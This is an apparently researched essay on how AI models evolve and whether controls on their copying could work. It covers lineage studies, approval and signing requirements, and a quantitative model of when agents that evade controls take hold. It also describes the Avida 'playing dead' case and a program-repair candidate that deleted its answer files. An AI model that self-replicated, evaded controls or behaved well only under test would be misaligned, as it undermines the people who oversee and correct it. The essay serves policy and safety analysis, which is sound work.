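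A first attempt could use public data. The dataset behind *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) covers models up to March 2025 and lists each one's creation date, downloads, licence, declared parent and relation to that parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* provides a later and larger dataset. Both would need a new snapshot of the Hugging Face hub, taken after recent models had had time to acquire descendants.

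The researchers would do best to start with families of small language models, because small models take little compute to run and language models have longer lineages than vision models. Horwitz and colleagues found that over 96% of vision models are one step from their original ancestor, compared with 55% of language models, and *Anatomy* reports some lineages nearly 40 generations deep. The researchers should leave out models from before March 2022, because Hugging Face gave them all the same creation date.

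To detect unintended selection, researchers could choose a few traits and write down how they will test for them before looking at any counts of descendants. For flattery, they could ask each model a set of factual questions twice, once neutrally and once after the user has stated a wrong opinion, and record how often it changes its answer to agree. They would also test a trait that should have no effect on copying, such as a preference for one of two equivalent phrases. If that trait appeared to be under strong selection, the method would be flawed.

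Most models have no descendants, so a simple random sample would contain very few parents. Researchers would do better to test every model with descendants in the chosen families, plus a random sample of the others, and weight the results to account for the unequal sampling. Kahana and colleagues have already evaluated more than 2,000 models, so a study of that size is practical. The researchers would test the children with the same questions, calculate both terms of the Price equation, and run the regression with benchmark scores, length of documentation, model size and the maker's following as competing explanations. They would then compare the result with simulated neutral histories and repeat the study on the next year's models.

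Existing studies cover parts of this. Horwitz and colleagues found that merged language models had 30% more influence on average than their unmerged siblings, measured by their descendants' downloads, but caution that merging may not be the cause. This comes close to measuring selection, but the trait compared is how people made the model. *Anatomy* compares parent models with their children, again using labels and documentation. Neither study tests whether a model's behaviour affects how many descendants it leaves.

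Even a well-designed study would detect only strong selection. If models that flatter leave 10% more descendants than other models, their share rises from 20% to about 21.6% in one generation. When ten models in a group of 1,000 account for half the copying, chance alone typically moves the share by about six points. Researchers would need to combine about sixty separate groups of this size to distinguish the effect from chance with reasonable confidence. Yet a 10% advantage is enough to spread a habit from 1% of models to half of them in 48 generations. A study that finds no selection for flattery would therefore rule out only a rapid spread of the habit.

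### What would stay hidden

Companies run many fine-tuned models that they never publish. If firms prefer agreeable models for their own products more than hobbyists do, the public record will understate how well such models reproduce. It could also overstate how well models reproduce when their traits matter mostly to hobbyists.

Test results also leave out traits that nobody tests for. Activity statistics can point to a component that lasts longer than chance would explain, but someone still has to guess what is unusual about it. Choosing which tests to publish is also difficult, because developers may select models that pass the published ones.

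Prompts and memory files change too quickly for an annual census to track. If agents copy and revise a prompt every hour, more than 8,000 rounds pass between censuses, and a habit could become common and disappear without appearing in either one. Only the operator can follow changes at that speed. A company that logged every copy could calculate the Price equation exactly each day, without having to infer parents. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep such lineage records for prompts, memory states and tool libraries.

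The log would still cover only the company's own systems. When someone pastes part of a prompt into another firm's agent, neither firm has a record linking the copy to its parent. A search for identical text might find the copy later, if both firms allowed the search and no agent had reworded the passage.

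## Proposed controls on copying, and whether they could backfire

Measurement can show that an unwanted trait is spreading, but stopping it requires removing one of the conditions that let it spread. In the abstract of their April paper, Müller and colleagues propose to "gate replication", to "treat model variants as genetic material" and to "reshape selection pressures". The first restricts copying, the second restricts what copies can inherit, and the third changes which variants people and programs copy most. None of these eliminates variation, since eliminating variation would require banning fine-tuning altogether.

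Rana and Singh would also make an agent's release conditional on six requirements. These requirements, which they call thresholds, are prohibitions and duties without numerical limits. Their letter is mainly about "high-impact" systems, a term it doesn't define, so a regulator would still have to decide which agents the requirements cover.

### Approval before an agent copies itself

Under the first proposal, an agent would need a person's approval before deploying a copy of itself or moving to another machine. Rana and Singh's requirements include three controls of this kind: agents may not acquire cloud computing on their own, may not deploy themselves unsupervised, and must run in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems.

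Cloud companies are best placed to enforce the first of these, because an agent needs an account with one of them to rent a machine. The firm that runs the agent can enforce the other two by withholding passwords and payment details. Much of this exists already. Cloud companies usually ask new customers for a payment card and limit how many powerful chips a new account can rent. Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, although users can turn this off.

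The burden of requiring approval depends on whose copying the rule covers. If it covers only copying by agents, it wouldn't affect a hobbyist who downloads a model and runs it at home, because she approves the copy herself. Researchers who study self-replication would need an exemption for isolated machines. Firms would lose time reviewing requests. If an agent starts 200 sub-agents and a person spends half a minute on each, the review takes 100 minutes, and that person would probably stop reading the requests long before the end. A firm could instead approve a budget in advance, such as up to 200 sub-agents for two hours on machines it already rents.

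According to The Brighter Side, Müller and colleagues also recommend licensing. Requiring a licence to host an open model would cost far more than a rule for agents, and the cost would fall mostly on universities and small developers, which have no legal department to handle the application.

A narrow ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild has support both from people who think the danger is near and from Boudry, who disputes that it is. The ban would bind companies but not criminals, and cloud companies can't enforce it on privately owned machines.

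### Records and review of what copies inherit

The second proposal would require each adapter and merge to have a record of its origins and to be reviewed before others build on it. Rana and Singh would extend the records to deployment settings and to reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Records alone don't block anything, but someone who finds a fault can use them to warn everyone who built on the faulty component, and a reviewer can use them to reject a merge when one of its parents has a known fault.

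Hub staff and the programmers who write fine-tuning and merging software would do most of this work. Hugging Face already has a field for a model's parent, though most developers leave it empty. It also scans uploads for malicious code, but not for undesirable model behavior. Mergekit, a popular merging program, saves the merge settings, including the parents' names, alongside the merged model. If fine-tuning programs saved similar records and hubs made the parent field compulsory, the records would improve with almost no extra work.

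Human review would be expensive. If a hub received 2,000 new models a day and each took an hour to review, it would need 250 full-time reviewers. It would make more sense to review a component only after other people have started to build on it, because nobody builds on most models. That would spare nearly all small developers from review, but a fault could spread a little before anyone looked.

An agent's memory file may contain customers' personal details, so a firm that keeps every version forever may be unable to honour a customer's request for deletion. The firm could instead keep only a hash of each version, which would show whether two agents had the same memory file but not what was in it.

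Rana and Singh also want developers to sign each variant of an agent and be able to revoke it. To sign a variant, a developer computes a hash of its files and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the files and whether they have changed since. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing AI models in 2025. To revoke a variant, the developer adds it to a public list, and software that checks the list won't run it.

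Revocation works fully on the developer's own servers, but the owner of a private machine can turn off the check for revoked models. Fine-tuning also changes a model's files, so a revoked model's descendants carry a different signature or none, and the revocation reaches them only if a record of descent links them to the parent. Even so, if 80% of the people who would have built on a model use software that checks the revocation list, revoking the model should cut its future descendants by about 80%. A signature identifies the developer but isn't evidence of how the model behaves. Signing costs almost nothing, but if firms came to accept only signatures from well-known organisations, few people would use an unknown student's model, however good it was.

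### Making unwanted traits unprofitable

Müller and colleagues propose routine testing for deception, so that deceptive models are less likely to be selected. Laboratories can test models before release. After release, the people who run leaderboards and hubs can test them and give lower rankings to those that fail, and large buyers can refuse to use them.

Boudry thinks the market already does much of this. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that AI companies now compete to make better-aligned models, with successive models scoring higher on alignment tests. Rinehart may be right, but scores would also rise if models became better at passing the tests without becoming safer.

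A test can remove deceptive models' advantage over honest ones without catching all of them. If deceptive models leave 20% more descendants than honest ones, removing just over one in six deceptive models is enough. If failing the test only lowers a model's ranking, the test has to catch more.

An experiment with robots suggests that the conditions of selection can determine whether honest or dishonest behaviour evolves. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising evolution experiments, describes how researchers bred robots with blue lights to find food and avoid poison. Under conditions that should favour altruism, the robots evolved to light up at the food, which guided others to it. When conditions favoured competition, some still lit up but parked behind the food, where others couldn't see the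 light. In some cases, after robots had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, their competitors evolved to light up at the poison.

Rana and Singh's remaining requirements also fall under testing. Before release, a developer would have to specify shutdown tests, which check whether people can still stop and correct the agent in situations unlike those in its training. An independent party would log the agent's riskiest uses of tools, so that neither the agent nor its operator could alter the log.

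Fixed costs are the main threat these controls pose to small developers. A $20,000 audit would hardly affect a large laboratory, but it would end a student's project. A hub could avoid this by running standard tests itself and publishing the results, though developers would then have a reason to select models that pass those tests.

### Does imperfect control select for escape?

All these controls are imperfect. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that attempts to control evolvable AI "(unless 100% efficient) will select for the capability to circumvent the control". The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares this to bacteria and pests evolving resistance to antibiotics and pesticides. Boudry accepts the point for AI systems that have already gone feral, and expects that they would be very hard to eradicate.

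The first part of the claim, that control gives an advantage to variants that evade it, is nearly true by definition if their copies inherit the ability to evade. The second part, that these variants will therefore outcompete the others, doesn't follow.

Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent are running without permission. In every round, a control removes 90% of them, and each survivor leaves three copies in the next round. Each copy therefore leaves 0.3 on average, and the 10,000 become 3,000, then 900, then 270. A rarer type evades the control half the time, so each of its copies leaves 1.5 on average, five times as many as an ordinary copy, as Müller and colleagues would predict. If a single evader's line grows at this average rate, it passes 10,000 copies after 23 rounds.

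But there has to be an evader first. The ordinary agents make about 4,300 further copies before they die out:

further copies = 10,000 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 4,286

If one new copy in 100,000 is an evader, there is only a 4% chance that any will appear. If one in 1,000 is, the chance is nearly 99%. An evader can also be unlucky, since the control removes half of them before they copy themselves even once. The probability q that an evader's line eventually dies out satisfies

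q = 0.5 + 0.5 × q³

because the evader is either gone at once or leaves three copies, whose lines must all die out. The solution is about 0.62, so an evader's line has a 38% chance of taking hold.

These figures give the chance that at least one evader's line takes hold, if there are none at the start:

| Ordinary copies at the start | Removed each round | Further copies made | Evaders are 1 in 100,000 | Evaders are 1 in 1,000 |
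|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 309 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 4,286 | 1.6% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 90,000 | 29% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 428,571 | 81% | Nearly 100% |

A weak control is the most likely to backfire, because the population shrinks slowly and makes many more copies as it does. Delay is just as bad, since having a hundred times as many copies when the control starts gives a hundred times as many chances for an evader to appear. Evaders may also exist already by then. If one in 1,000 of the original 10,000 copies were an evader, there would be about ten, and the chance that all their lines died out would be below 1%.

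Even common evaders will eventually die out if the control removes enough of them. When each survivor leaves three copies, the control has to remove more than two thirds of a type to eliminate it. Removing 70% of the evaders instead of 50% would leave an average of 0.9 copies per evader, so their numbers would shrink. The control can miss some copies of every type, as long as it removes more than two thirds of each.

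### Rescue, resistance and smallpox

Biologists call the danger in this example evolutionary rescue, in which a dying population survives because a variant that can grow appears in time. Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt set out a theory of it in 1995, and Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez later tested it by exposing yeast to normally lethal concentrations of salt. Large populations recovered more often than small ones. Conservationists hope for the rescue of endangered species this way, but anyone trying to eliminate a population wants to prevent it.

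Antibiotics illustrate both failure and success. When doctors first treated tuberculosis with streptomycin alone in the 1940s, many patients improved and then relapsed with resistant bacteria. Adding a second drug made such relapses much rarer, because bacteria that resisted one drug were usually still vulnerable to the other. If one bacterium in a million resists each drug, and the two kinds of resistance arise independently, only one in a trillion resists both.

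Imperfect controls can still eliminate something that spreads, as they did with smallpox. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, even though not everyone had been vaccinated. In the later years of the campaign, health workers looked for cases and vaccinated the people around each case. It helped that the virus lived only in humans, its rash was easy to recognise, and one vaccine worked against every known strain.

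AI components have few of these advantages. A model that agrees too readily has no symptom as visible as the smallpox rash. A deleted model can survive on private computers and come back years later, much as a virus can persist in animals. An agent that copies itself onto other people's machines would be easier to notice, so the smallpox strategy of finding cases and clearing the machines around them might work better against it.

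The comparison with biology also depends on how evaders arise. Bacteria have to wait for a lucky mutation, but *Evolving AI* (2026), a post on the blog NeuroLogica, argues that AI systems could quickly test a great many possibilities and make the changes they need on purpose. A person who wants an agent to escape control can do the same. Evaders might then arise far more often than they would through random change, and the right-hand column of the table would apply. Sharing components adds to the risk, because an agent that has learned to evade one control can pass the method to an agent that already evades another.

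### Playing dead in Avida

The same post reports that Müller and colleagues want developers to run evolving AI only in a sandbox, and to release the results after sufficient testing. The post cautions that a system prone to deception might appear safe until its release. Programs far too simple to plan such deception have already done something similar.

Charles Ofria co-created Avida, a platform on which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Unlike the programs in Tierra, each has its own protected memory. Programs that perform set tasks run faster and so copy themselves faster. Lehman and colleagues recount that Ofria wanted to study how the programs cope with frequent mutations. To isolate that effect, he tried to stop them from evolving faster copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, moved the mutant into a separate test environment and measured how fast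 it copied itself. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

Copying speed stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so mutants that copied quickly elsewhere appeared not to copy at all.

He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped but didn't solve the problem, because organisms evolved that randomly performed the speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and could still benefit from the task later. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each lineage while the organisms were running, and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

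Lehman and colleagues group this case with others in which a researcher's measure rewarded something different from what the researcher wanted. They conclude that this mismatch is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people, and that evolution can often reach a loophole in a measure more easily than the intended result. In another of their cases, a program-repair system scored candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the test was written, every candidate then received a perfect score.

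They also stress that researchers can overcome such obstacles. In the program-repair experiments, better scoring rules or bans on certain behaviours eventually produced working repairs. Their collection can't show how often controls fail, because they selected the accounts from 90 submissions for being surprising.

The Avida case is a reason to monitor AI components after release rather than rely on tests beforehand. If people kept deleting the variants that failed a test, they could end up with a model that behaves well only under test, even though no person or model intended to deceive. Ofria's remedy resembles the lineage records that Rana and Singh ask for, but he could also observe every organism and delete it immediately. A laboratory can do that with agents on its own machines, but hub staff can't do it with models that people have downloaded.

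### What malware suggests about the danger

If some evaders get through, Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins, and he sees computer viruses as the closest precedent. A new virus may have the advantage for a time, and some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have caught up long before every computer was infected. In the comments under his essay, Boudry calls this a "decades-long natural experiment" that began in the 1980s, and says viruses have never come close to bringing down civilisation.

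People can live with malware without eradicating it, though it can be very costly. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from 2008 onwards, and security companies were still finding it more than ten years later. NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage by a US government estimate.

Computer viruses are a limited guide to evolving AI, since Boudry and Friederich themselves class most of them as only a marginal case of natural selection. Viruses that alter their code mostly change their appearance, not what they do, and human programmers produce the real improvements. Forty years of malware are therefore much better evidence about how defenders cope with human attackers than about programs that adapt by themselves.

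One of Boudry's readers adds that every processor has an owner who wants to use it, and that an AI system could hardly hide the amount of computing it would need to improve itself. This is a good argument about training large models, but a weaker one about running small models, some of which fit on a laptop. It doesn't apply to an agent that earns money and openly rents its machines.

Boudry also notes that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less deadly over time. But a fungus that infects amphibians has probably driven dozens of species to extinction, partly because it can survive in other species while one dies out. Müller and colleagues offer a different precedent, according to The Brighter Side. When cyanobacteria began to produce oxygen, they made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life, without competing with them for any particular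 resource. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so a system that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert resources that people need to survive.

That conclusion holds only if nothing limits the copying, and Boudry replies that other AI systems would limit it. He thinks people will need docile, well-aligned systems to hunt down feral ones. He concedes that humans drove many large animals to extinction, but says those animals had no comparably intelligent defenders. He thinks the danger becomes existential only if a rogue system improves itself so fast that nobody has time to respond, which he considers very implausible.

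The defending systems may be less independent than Boudry assumes. If they descend from the same few base models as the feral ones, a trick that works on one could work on many of them. His argument is strongest against the prediction that a single escape would end in disaster. It is less reassuring about smaller harms that last for years, as the Conficker worm did.

### Precaution and its price

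Müller and colleagues think people should act before this uncertainty is resolved. They cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment. The principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that, because some experts consider the collapse of human society possible, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

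Their conclusion goes beyond the principle. The declaration calls for cost-effective measures, which requires comparing costs, but a rule of preparing for the worst outcome excludes that comparison. Under such a rule, the most pessimistic expert's forecast would also determine the response.

Boudry objects that the precautionary principle counts the risks of a new technology but not what people lose by going without it. He blames it for the opposition to nuclear power, which he says led to tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. In 2021 several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, though Covid-19 caused far more of them. But he accepts that AI may be different, and notes that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a persistent critic of the principle, allows for an "anti-catastrophe principle" when a risk is truly terrible and irreversible.

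The two sides disagree less about policy than about principle. Few people would lose anything if agents needed approval to rent computers, so even a small chance of catastrophe could justify that rule. Boudry also supports a ban on self-replicating agents in the wild. But his examples of a vaccine and a power station count against broader measures, because people lose the benefits of these technologies when regulators block them, and the same is true of open models.

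Boudry also doubts that anyone can foresee which feral AI systems would cause trouble. He notes that before 2020, many epidemiologists expected the next pandemic to come from influenza. This uncertainty is a reason to control copying without permission, the step all such systems share, rather than draw up a list of dangerous traits. Boudry adds that a ban on markets selling exotic animals would only have lowered the risk of a new disease, not eliminated it. Lowering the risk would still have been worthwhile.

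The urgency of these controls is harder to judge. The Brighter Side reports that Müller and colleagues said in April that known agents could not fully self-replicate, but in July cited tests in which AI systems had copied themselves. Both statements can be true, because an agent may be able to copy its files without being able to keep the copy running. If controls work best when they start while copies are few, this gap is a reason to build them now, even if Boudry is right that feral AI is some way off.

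### "Absolute and complete" control

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research recommends above all that the reproduction of AI systems stay under centralised human control, which "needs to be absolute and complete". Control must be perfect if any imperfection selects for escape and escape then succeeds. The example above shows that escape can fail even when it is selected for, which removes much of the reason for demanding perfect control.

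Absolute control is also unachievable for components that are already public. No single party can permit, see, stop and withdraw copies of an open model. An authority that wanted all four powers would need access to every computer that could run such a model. A compressed model may be smaller than a film file, and inspecting private machines for files of that size would require surveillance on a scale that most people would reject for other reasons.

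Governments could limit the copying of future models by forbidding developers to publish weights. Such a ban would have prevented much of the research on inheritance and popularity among AI components, because outsiders like Kahana, Horwitz and their colleagues did it by downloading thousands of models and comparing them. Closed laboratories could do such work on their own models but would have less reason to publish bad news.

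Central control also creates dangers. A government or company that approves every copy can favour friends and shut out rivals. A thief who stole the approving authority's signing key could make any agent look legitimate. If the authority approved only a handful of models, most AI systems would descend from them and share any fault that its tests missed.

Several separate controls can be harder to evade than one central control of the same strength. Suppose a cloud company, a payment firm and the maker of a computer's operating system each independently stop 60% of unauthorised copies. Only 6.4% of copies get past all three, and if each of those is replaced by three new ones, the population shrinks to about a fifth of its size every round. A variant that completely evades one control still shrinks by about half, because the other two stop 84% of its copies. It must evade two to grow. A single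 authority that stopped 93.6% of copies would be just as effective at first, but a variant that evaded it would triple every round. The advantage of separate controls disappears if all three firms buy the same detection program, because a variant that evaded one firm would then evade them all.
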